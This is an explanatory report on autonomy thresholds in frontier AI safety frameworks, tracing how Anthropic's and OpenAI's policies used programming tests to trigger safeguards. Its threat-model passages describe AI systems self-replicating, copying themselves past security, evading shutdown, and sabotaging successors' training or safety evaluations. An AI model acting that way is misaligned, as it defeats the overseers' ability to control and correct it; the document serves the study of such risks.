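# Autonomy thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks: software engineering or broader agent abilities

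## What is an autonomy threshold, and where can programming skill enter it?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names levels of dangerous ability and commits to stronger safeguards once one of its models reaches them. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared twelve such policies in the December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

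Several frameworks also have, or once had, an autonomy threshold, which is roughly the point at which a model could do serious damage or build its own successors with nobody guiding it. Developers have rewritten this part more than once, and they have relied on programming to define the threshold or to test for it. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to take several steps towards a goal. Many agents now move money, fill in forms and write to strangers while producing hardly any code, so the reliance on programming is open to question.

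Frameworks spread beyond the first few companies after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and South Korean governments announced. The signatories voluntarily promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each developer still defines its own thresholds.

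### How a threshold leads to a safeguard

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a promise that if a model has capability X (the capability threshold), the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it does not. In Karnofsky's example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that ordinary customers cannot easily get that help from it. Y usually means protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, limiting what people can do with the model after release, or both. Of the twelve policies METR reviewed, eleven cover the weights, all twelve cover deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

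An autonomy threshold uses ability as a proxy for harm, which is what the developer cares about. Other industries can limit risk more directly. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, want AI companies to set similar limits, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend using the risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends the same compromise in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), but cautions that capability alone may not reflect how people could use a system after its release. This limitation is important for agents, because giving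 a model access to a bank account could let it do more harm without changing its ability.

Someone also has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. The observation that decides this is called the trigger, and it can fall well short of proof. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity threshold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The new measures included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, encryption of the weights and closer monitoring. Some weeks later, when the first safeguards were already in place, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet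 the threshold and that the company had delayed parts of its development and release.

### Why autonomy is on the list

Thresholds for weapons mostly concern how much a model helps a person with a harmful aim. Autonomy matters because that person may become less necessary, or unnecessary. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) gave two reasons for tracking autonomy. First, an autonomous model lets malicious people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down. Second, a model needs autonomy to copy itself out of the developer's computers, improve itself and acquire resources.

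Autonomy thresholds cover two rather different dangers. Autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, means that an AI system obtains resources, runs copies of itself and copes with obstacles without human help. The fear is that people could not switch such a system off. AI R&D automation means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. This can be dangerous even if no system escapes. METR describes the concern as capabilities, including dangerous ones, growing faster than developers can supply oversight and safeguards.

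Karnofsky counts autonomy among four domains of risk and describes it as the ways in which models could create or accumulate significant resources without humans in the loop. Only one of his six thresholds, the automation of AI R&D, represents that domain. He explains that he dropped some candidates, such as autonomous research in other fields, because another threshold seemed a good proxy or early warning for them.

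Programming is clearly relevant to both dangers. AI research happens largely in code, and a model trying to keep copies of itself running will probably have to set up a server. But it will also have to pay for the server, pass an identity check and perhaps persuade a suspicious supplier, and it is much less clear that a programming test measures any of these abilities.

### Three points of entry for programming

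Suppose a developer wants a threshold for models that could keep themselves running without human help. Programming skill can enter its policy through the wording of the threshold, a checkpoint or a proxy test. The three policy sentences that follow are invented examples.

Programming skill can be part of the threshold's definition, as in *"A model reaches the autonomy threshold when it can do a senior software engineer's job without supervision."* Under this wording, a model could never cross the threshold by earning money or handling people, however well it did so. Microsoft's actual framework, as METR quotes it, is less rigid. A model reaches the "High" level of "Advanced Autonomy" if it can complete a range of generalist tasks worth several days of human labour, or if it can complete the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level. A model can therefore reach this level through coding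 alone, or through generalist tasks even if it codes poorly.

The statement "We will treat the autonomy threshold as out of reach for any model that fails most of our half-day programming tasks" sets a checkpoint, a level of ability below the threshold at which the developer begins closer testing. The threshold itself may not mention code. The developer reasons that any model able to sustain itself could also pass these tasks, so a model that fails them cannot sustain itself. Karnofsky recommends this kind of reasoning. He suggests that developers describe a "limit eval", the hardest test of a dangerous ability that they could in principle run, and then build tests that are easier to run and that measure things a model must be able to do to pass it. Failing one of these easier tests is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

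This reasoning holds only if autonomy requires programming skill. If a model could support itself by answering mail and selling services, failing half-day programming tasks would not show that it lacked autonomy. Whether or not programming is required, passing shows little except that further investigation is needed. Karnofsky expected that as models improved, easy tests would stop giving either reassurance or clear signs of danger.

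*"We estimate a model's ability to earn money and keep itself running from its score at repairing open-source software."* This is a proxy test, which measures something easier to measure in place of the ability named in the threshold. It relies more on programming skill than the checkpoint does. The developer takes a low score as a sign of safety and a high score as a sign of danger, which works only if the two abilities rise and fall together. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer could be yes for one generation of models and no for the next.

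The checkpoint and the proxy test don't appear in the threshold itself, but they may largely determine whether a model is judged to have reached it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the published policies, scored every provider below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate and found that thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable". When the wording is this vague, the choice of tests effectively sets the threshold, so one that doesn't mention code can become a coding threshold in practice if those tests measure programming.

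### What a trigger can measure

A hypothetical agent manages forty holiday flats for their owner. It operates the booking sites through computer use, which means reading the screen and using a mouse and keyboard as a person would. It also uses tool calling, which means sending structured requests to outside services, here the owner's bank and mail account. It plans the cleaners' week, rearranges it when someone falls ill, and negotiates refunds with guests. It doesn't write code and would do it badly if asked.

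This agent would score low on a trigger that measures software engineering skill (the ability to write, repair and run programs) but high on one that measures wider agent ability, such as computer use, tool calling, planning and dealing with people. It would score nothing on AI R&D automation, which covers a narrower subject than software engineering but is more demanding, since a researcher has to choose which experiment is worth the computing time and interpret unclear results. A model could program very well and still depend on people for both.

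Access and reliance are a separate matter again. Access means the agent's affordances: the tools, permissions, accounts and network connections it has been given. Reliance means how far people depend on it and have stopped checking. Neither is a property of the model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar separation, in somewhat different words. They use "agency" for the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which a limited set of tools restricts, and "autonomy" for the extent to which the designers let an agent work without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background unwatched, has little agency and a great deal of autonomy. The authors place users on a scale of five roles, from an operator who makes the decisions to an observer, and argue that developers can choose a place on it whatever the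 model's capability. (Safety frameworks generally use "autonomy" for something the model is able to do, so the same word covers an ability in one literature and a design decision in the other.)

Two changes to the holiday-flat agent show how the measures can diverge. In the first, the owner stops it from making payments and approves every message before it is sent. In the second, she keeps its permissions the same but replaces the underlying model with one that is much better at programming.

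| What the trigger measures | Original agent, unchecked, with payment rights | Same model, owner approves every step | Better programmer, unchecked, with payment rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering skill | Low | Low | High |
| Wider agent ability | High | High | Unknown until someone tests it |
| AI R&D automation | None | None | Unknown, perhaps some |
| Access and reliance | High | Low | High |

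The original agent and the supervised one use the same model, so no test of the model could distinguish them. They differ only in how much damage they could do before anyone noticed. The Seoul commitments allow companies to define thresholds by deployment context as well as by model capability, so a threshold could take this difference into account. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed.

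### How a coding trigger can fail

One kind of failure is a miss, where a coding trigger does not fire for a dangerous system. Suppose a criminal uses fifty thousand copies of the holiday-flat agent to rent out flats that do not exist. Each copy would do badly on a programming test, so a policy that relied on such tests would not respond.

That fraud may not be the sort of harm a framework exists to prevent. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. He gives fraud as an example that might fall short, because banks could improve their defences after the early incidents. To show that a threshold based on programming skill misses a dangerous system, a critic therefore has to show that a system with weak programming skills could do harm on that scale, not just that it can do useful things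 without code.

A developer could avoid misses by setting its triggers very low, but safeguards cost money and cause delays. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models.

The trigger can also set off safeguards that do not address the danger, which is a mismatch. Suppose the version of the agent with the better programming model crosses the coding threshold, and the developer responds by tightening security around the model's weights. The model is now harder to steal, but the agent can still pay anyone from the owner's account. A spending limit or human approval for large transfers would help with that.

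According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 revision, a model that reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement triggers security controls. Those controls suit the risk that someone will steal a system able to speed up AI research, but they do much less to stop an agent from misusing access its owner gave it. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's tools and network connections address that problem more directly, but a cybersecurity threshold triggered them. More varied tests could reduce the number of missed capabilities, but a mismatch between the risk and the safeguards would remain until the developer changed the safeguards attached to the threshold.

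## What has Anthropic counted as dangerous autonomy?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that threshold with one for automated AI research, and in February 2026 it added another for models that people trust with sensitive systems. Until 2026 Anthropic largely used programming tasks to decide when to start looking for dangerous autonomy, though it never treated programming itself as the danger.

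### Version 1.0: self-replication, tested at a command prompt

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the leading models of the day, including Claude 2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of people deliberately causing a catastrophe, for instance by helping them make biological weapons, or if it showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability".

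Anthropic defined those early signs by a test developed with advice from ARC Evals, the group now called METR. The test was meant to measure how close a model was to accumulating resources (through fraud, for example), navigating computer systems, carrying out coherent strategies and avoiding shutdown in the real world. Each task had to be one that a competent but not world-class expert could finish in roughly 2 to 8 hours. The model had ten attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. The budget for each attempt was about $1,000, Anthropic's estimate of what an expert would cost for eight hours. A model that passed at least half of the tasks reached the threshold.

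These rules made the threshold easy to reach. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anthropic argued that a 10% success rate could probably be raised much higher fairly easily. To get early warning, the company planned to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold (effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved). It aimed to set the tests so that a model that only just passed would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous.

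Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders. One was ordinary software development, adding a feature to an open-source web framework. Another was machine learning engineering, retraining an open-source language model to give it a hidden behaviour. The other three were hacking exercises: imitating a web service to collect its users' credentials, exploiting a flaw in a server, and writing a program that spreads across a test network. The model worked on all five by typing commands at a command prompt. So all five tasks were programming or closely related technical work, although the outcome Anthropic feared was replication.

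None of the tasks required the model to earn money, pass an identity check or win anybody's trust. Anthropic removed some of these obstacles on purpose. When a task needed a cloud computing account, Anthropic gave the model one that was already funded and approved, and in one case it explained that it was not trying to test whether the model could get past anti-bot measures. A model could therefore pass the whole test while being unable to open an account, and a model skilled at fraud would still fail if it was bad at using the command line.

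Anthropic expected to change the tasks substantially, and it replaced them within a year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the replacements as a stronger test of whether a model can do tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. The benchmark was now task length, and the tasks were already less closely related to fraud, resources and survival.

Reaching the autonomy threshold would trigger measures aimed more at what people might do with the model than at what it might do on its own. The ASL-3 security measures mainly made the model's weights harder to steal, and further measures made the released model harder to misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training if the security measures were not ready, unless it concluded that the test had been too cautious and wrote a new one. It wrote that an ASL-3 model would probably be unable to get past even simple security or to persist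 in the real world. That left a small risk that someone would steal the model and that later improvements would let it survive and spread.

Anthropic left full replication for ASL-4, a level it sketched but did not define. An ASL-4 model might be able to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. The sketch also included a model whose weights would massively boost a malicious AI development programme. Version 1.0 therefore included both dangers that autonomy thresholds cover, but had a working test for only one of them.

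### Version 2.0: self-replication becomes a checkpoint

In October 2024, Anthropic (2024) separated the abilities that call for stronger protection from the protections themselves, and began using "ASL" only for the protections. It dropped the threshold for self-replication and added one for AI research. A model could reach the new threshold either by being able to do all the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or by causing a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute.

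Anthropic counted progress as dramatically faster if two years' worth happened in one. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' worth would be 35 × 35, which it rounded to about 1,000-fold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later explained that the 35-fold figure multiplies three annual gains: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and, by an informal estimate, threefold from improvements made after the main training run.

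Version 2.0 kept the tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours as a checkpoint. Version 1.0 had treated them as precursors of replication, and the ones Anthropic chose happened to be programming exercises. Version 2.0 made programming part of the definition by setting the checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of "2-8 hour software engineering tasks". Reaching it would not automatically require stronger safeguards, but Anthropic would test for the full AI research threshold, report on its progress and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. If a model failed to reach the checkpoint, Anthropic would treat that as sufficient to rule out the AI research threshold.

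The inference is reasonable for the researcher part of the threshold. A junior researcher at an AI company writes and runs a great deal of code, and a model that cannot manage half a day of engineering could hardly do the whole job. The inference is less secure for dramatic acceleration, because a model might speed up the field by suggesting better experiments for human engineers to program. That combination of abilities would be unusual, but the threshold was supposed to cover any model that had this effect.

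Anthropic described the checkpoint as a step towards two kinds of autonomous system: those that could automate AI research, and those that could earn revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in operations that were hard to shut down. Replication, unlike AI research, no longer had a threshold. Anthropic promised to reconsider its list of thresholds when a model reached the checkpoint, but a model that programmed badly would not have prompted that review, even if it could support itself by other means. As a more general protection, the policy required Anthropic to argue in its full assessments that it was not ignoring any threat that carried a substantial risk.

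Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. It had made self-replication a trigger so that it would have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3 protections. It added the AI research threshold because rapid advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks, and because automated AI research might be an early sign that research in other fields would soon be automated too.

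In an online discussion of the new policy, one critic objected that Anthropic had downgraded a trigger to a promise of closer evaluation without explaining why. The critic considered self-replication worrying enough already and the ability to automate AI research potentially catastrophic. In the critic's view, Anthropic had replaced an early trigger with one that would apply only when the danger was much greater.

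The objection goes slightly too far, since Anthropic gave a reason and attached some actions to the checkpoint. But the reason amounts to a change of mind that Anthropic did not argue for. Version 1.0 supplies part of the missing argument. If a model at this level would probably not survive on its own, strict security against theft is a heavy response to its autonomy. That would justify a higher threshold for replication, perhaps the one Anthropic had sketched for ASL-4, but it does not explain why replication should have no threshold.

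The critic also disliked the new way of judging whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 1.0 set a pass mark of half the tasks. Under version 2.0, Anthropic's staff would write a case that the model was far enough below each threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) would judge it. Anthropic preferred this because fixed tests might miss new risks or be triggered too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Another participant pointed out that version 1.0 had not fixed its tests in detail either. The critic accepted this but maintained that the company's own judgement had replaced a fairly objective condition.

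Version 2.0 was stricter in one respect, because it required acting as though a model had crossed the threshold unless Anthropic could make the case that it had not. For AI research, though, that case was easy to make as long as models kept failing the programming tasks.

### Version 2.1: two levels of automated research

In March 2025 Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause dramatic acceleration, again meaning growth of about 1,000-fold in a year. Confusingly, AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 security standard. AI R&D-5 required at least the ASL-4 standard, which would protect the weights against theft by states but which Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail.

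Both levels also required Anthropic to write what it called an affirmative case. In it, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (ones their developers did not intend) and explain how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic kept the checkpoint and now treated failure to reach it as enough to rule out both levels. If a model failed programming tasks of a few hours, Anthropic could therefore conclude that the model was unable to replace a junior researcher or double the speed of the whole field. Anthropic also removed version 2.0's phrase "as assessed by performance on representative tasks" from its detailed definition of the researcher level. That made it less clear what would count as evidence once a model had passed the checkpoint.

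Version 2.2, in May 2025, slightly narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's explanation, in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the threats behind AI R&D-4 "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company. The security standard attached to AI R&D-4 therefore addressed a different problem from the one that most concerned Anthropic at that level, and only the affirmative case dealt with sabotage directly.

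Later that month Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections because of the risk from weapons. One commenter on the policy noticed that a model reaching AI R&D-4 would therefore require no new protection against theft or misuse. The commenter wished that Anthropic had set AI R&D-4 at the old checkpoint, tasks of 2 to 8 hours, because models seemed to be roughly at that level and ASL-3 seemed a sensible response to it. In the commenter's view, the same protections would be inadequate for an unlimited number of automated researchers working in parallel. A lower threshold would also have given Anthropic practice applying its policy before the stakes rose.

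This proposal would have matched the safeguards to the ability much better, but it would have turned a programming test from an early sign into the threshold itself. Anthropic would have had to apply stronger safeguards to any model that could do half a day's engineering, whether or not it was any good at research.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. Two weeks later it removed the threshold.

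### Versions 3.0 to 3.4: the pace of AI progress

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, introduced a threshold called "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and probably better suited to the strengths of current systems. Faster AI research could also quickly bring on all the other dangers.

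Anthropic dropped the software engineering checkpoint. It wrote that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible, but it did not add any. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the new threshold took its working definition from AI R&D-5. A model would reach the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic also removed the lower level, at which a model could replace a junior researcher, and the commitment to write an affirmative case when a model reached that level.

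Readers soon found the new definition ambiguous. "Two years of progress in one" could mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it meant the first. It revised the threshold again in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Under that version, Anthropic will treat the threshold as reached if either its staff-replacement condition or its acceleration condition holds.

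The staff-replacement condition is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its Research Scientists and Research Engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. This is far more demanding than AI R&D-4, because a model that could replace any junior researcher might still depend on senior people to decide which ideas deserve months of computing time. Replacing the whole staff requires engineering skill, but a model that could do all the engineering would not meet the condition if it lacked scientific judgement.

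The acceleration condition holds if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. The new rate must be twice what the company would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, rather than from causes such as more staff or computing power. Progress would then seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continued.

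To illustrate doubling the rate of progress, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. This growth compounds, so two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. A developer is progressing at double the rate if it achieves 81-fold growth in one year, and 18-fold growth (twice nine) would fall well short.

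The same figures show why doubling researchers' productivity is a weaker condition. Suppose AI tools make researchers productive enough that algorithms improve at double the usual pace, ninefold in a year instead of threefold, but computing power still only triples. Total growth that year is then 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. In the table, the 9-fold and 81-fold growth rates in the first and third cases are Anthropic's, and the other two cases are invented.

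| What happens in one year | Growth without AI help | Actual growth | Normal years of progress | Double the normal rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 9-fold | 9-fold | 1 | No |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress only | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 | No |
| AI doubles the pace of progress overall | 9-fold | 81-fold | 2 | Yes |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 | No |

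The last case prompted the July revision. If a shortage of chips would have cut growth to threefold, but AI systems doing research brought it back up to ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate of progress in what looked like an ordinary year. Anthropic decided that the acceleration condition should not count this case, because if other factors keep slowing progress while AI keeps speeding it up, there could be good reason to expect the existing trend to continue. The company wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

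The exclusion makes sense if the concern is that capabilities will outrun safeguards, because at a constant rate of progress people have as much time as before to work on safeguards. But it is risky if the slowdown is temporary, because progress could speed up abruptly once the chip shortage ended and no longer hid AI's contribution. Anthropic could act in advance, since the condition also covers acceleration that it expects. The staff-replacement condition would also apply if the models could by then do all the research, however slow overall progress was. During a slowdown, a model that did a large share of the research but not all of it would not reach the threshold unless Anthropic expected progress to accelerate.

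Version 3 also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development (which it calls "eyes on everything"), assess its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results with some outside review. The industry recommendations are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that neither a powerful state nor a malicious insider, including its own chief executive, could use the model to help cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that the model itself is unlikely to cause one.

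Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It commits to delaying development and deployment as necessary if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Otherwise, it decides for itself whether to delay.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as a plan of action that depends on trust in the company. He thinks it does not reflect the risks of powerful AI as he understands them, especially on automated research. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite for Anthropic, expected some people to be upset. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledges that the policy moves away from hard commitments, but adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar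 promises.

Williams and Freund are more sympathetic than Mowshowitz, though they worry that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also report that the older versions gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This matters most when the decision depends on judgement, as Anthropic said it increasingly did for AI R&D-4. Weaker consequences reduce this incentive, but they also make the declaration less useful. The new threshold still leaves Anthropic to judge how fast AI would have progressed without automation.

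### A threshold for access and reliance

Version 3.0 also introduced a threshold unrelated to the speed of research. Anthropic first called it "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" and had renamed it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by version 3.4. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

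This definition does not include programming skill. Two of its conditions, reliance and access, describe how people use a model, and the policy accordingly lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". A company could therefore bring a model below the threshold by removing access. A model still needs some ability to meet the threshold, but only a moderate amount.

Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models that AI companies use extensively in their own work. Such a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Later the threshold might also apply to models working inside governments. A model in an AI company probably does much of its work in code, so it may still use programming to commit sabotage. But the definition would also cover damage a model could do by giving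 misleading advice or slanting a safety assessment.

The recommended safeguard is for a developer to make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage of this kind. At first the argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the model is unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably have to include restrictions on access, review of the model's code, monitoring of its behaviour, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage its users. Anthropic itself promises to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in regular Risk Reports. It expects to meet the recommended standard continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

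In 2023, Anthropic used "autonomy" to mean replication. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a trusted system has sensitive access, as "Autonomy threat model 1".

The holiday-flat agent would not reach this threshold, despite its access to the owner's bank account, because nothing it could sabotage would make a global catastrophe more likely. The same is true of fifty thousand copies of it renting out flats that do not exist. The threshold also doesn't clearly cover the original fear of self-replication. A model's escape from a trusted position inside an AI company might count as sabotage, but if a criminal released a stolen or freely available model to support itself by fraud, nobody would have relied on the model or given it sensitive access. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about replication, and two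 of them concern chemical and biological weapons.

### After version 3.4

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest version of the policy. Anthropic reportedly put part of the policy into effect in November 2026, shortly before its planned stock market flotation. The source is Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that cites the Financial Times. It is unclear which threshold was involved.

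Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Such a pause does not require a model to have crossed any threshold, because Anthropic has stated explicitly since version 3.1 that it may pause whenever it thinks fit.

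## Why did OpenAI divide "model autonomy" into separate categories?

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, put escaping from the company's computers, earning money and machine learning engineering on a single autonomy scale. In April 2025 OpenAI split this category into three. It gave AI self-improvement its own thresholds and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research, saying it did not yet understand those two dangers well enough. Anthropic had made a similar choice six months earlier, but OpenAI also published the criteria it used, so outsiders can check the decision against them.

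### One scale for several abilities

In the 2023 beta version of its framework, OpenAI rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when explicitly told to |
| Medium | Reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, *or* complete well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial codebase |
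| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks in a real production codebase that amount to a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably with minimal human instruction, *or* copy itself out past current security, *or* do AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI's examples of acquiring resources were starting a rented server and completing a job on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. Its example at the High level was a change to OpenAI's own code that trains a new model to be better at editing code. For the research part of Critical, its example was a model finding and confirming a way to get the same results with half the computing power.

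A model could reach Medium through either everyday tasks or coding, but it could reach High only through machine learning engineering. It could qualify as Critical without coding, by supporting itself financially. A model that supported itself through freelance work but programmed badly could therefore have gone from Medium to Critical without passing through High.

This gap mattered because most of the protections began at High. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was High or lower. A High rating before safeguards also required tighter security against theft. So OpenAI would have had an early warning about a model learning to do AI research, but not about one learning to support itself through odd jobs.

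OpenAI justified the Medium level only by its coding half. It wrote that completing well-specified tasks showed a strong understanding of programming and a moderate ability to handle real-world errors. It mentioned wider abilities when it explained the Critical level, where it expected a model to make plans across many kinds of work, from typing commands on a server to organising freelance jobs. It put its tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) under persuasion, so the autonomy scale didn't cover whether a model could overcome a supplier's suspicions.

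The advantage of a single scale was that whichever danger appeared first would raise the rating. But OpenAI could not tell from the rating alone how to respond. Isolating a model from the internet makes escape harder but does little about a model that speeds up research from inside the company. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

### What OpenAI decided to track

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two kinds of category. For a Tracked Category, OpenAI sets thresholds, tests each major release against them and prepares safeguards. For a Research Category, it promises to study the danger and develop better tests, but sets no thresholds. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work.

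OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning OpenAI can identify a causal path to severe harm, and measurable, meaning OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm. It must be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be net new, meaning nobody could have caused the same outcome at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning either people feel the harm at once or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

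Three categories met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that self-improvement posed a distinct risk because it could accelerate AI capabilities rapidly and in ways that are hard to track. It described this risk as plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It also tested for self-improvement differently than it would for the rest of the old autonomy category. OpenAI judged that its threat models for long-range autonomy and replication (its accounts of how they would lead to harm) were "not yet sufficiently mature", though both could qualify later.

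OpenAI no longer separately mentions self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the developer's computers. It now covers part of this danger under cybersecurity, where it warns that a model that is skilled at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get around the company's isolation and monitoring.

### The thresholds for self-improvement

A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development.

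A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation every four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

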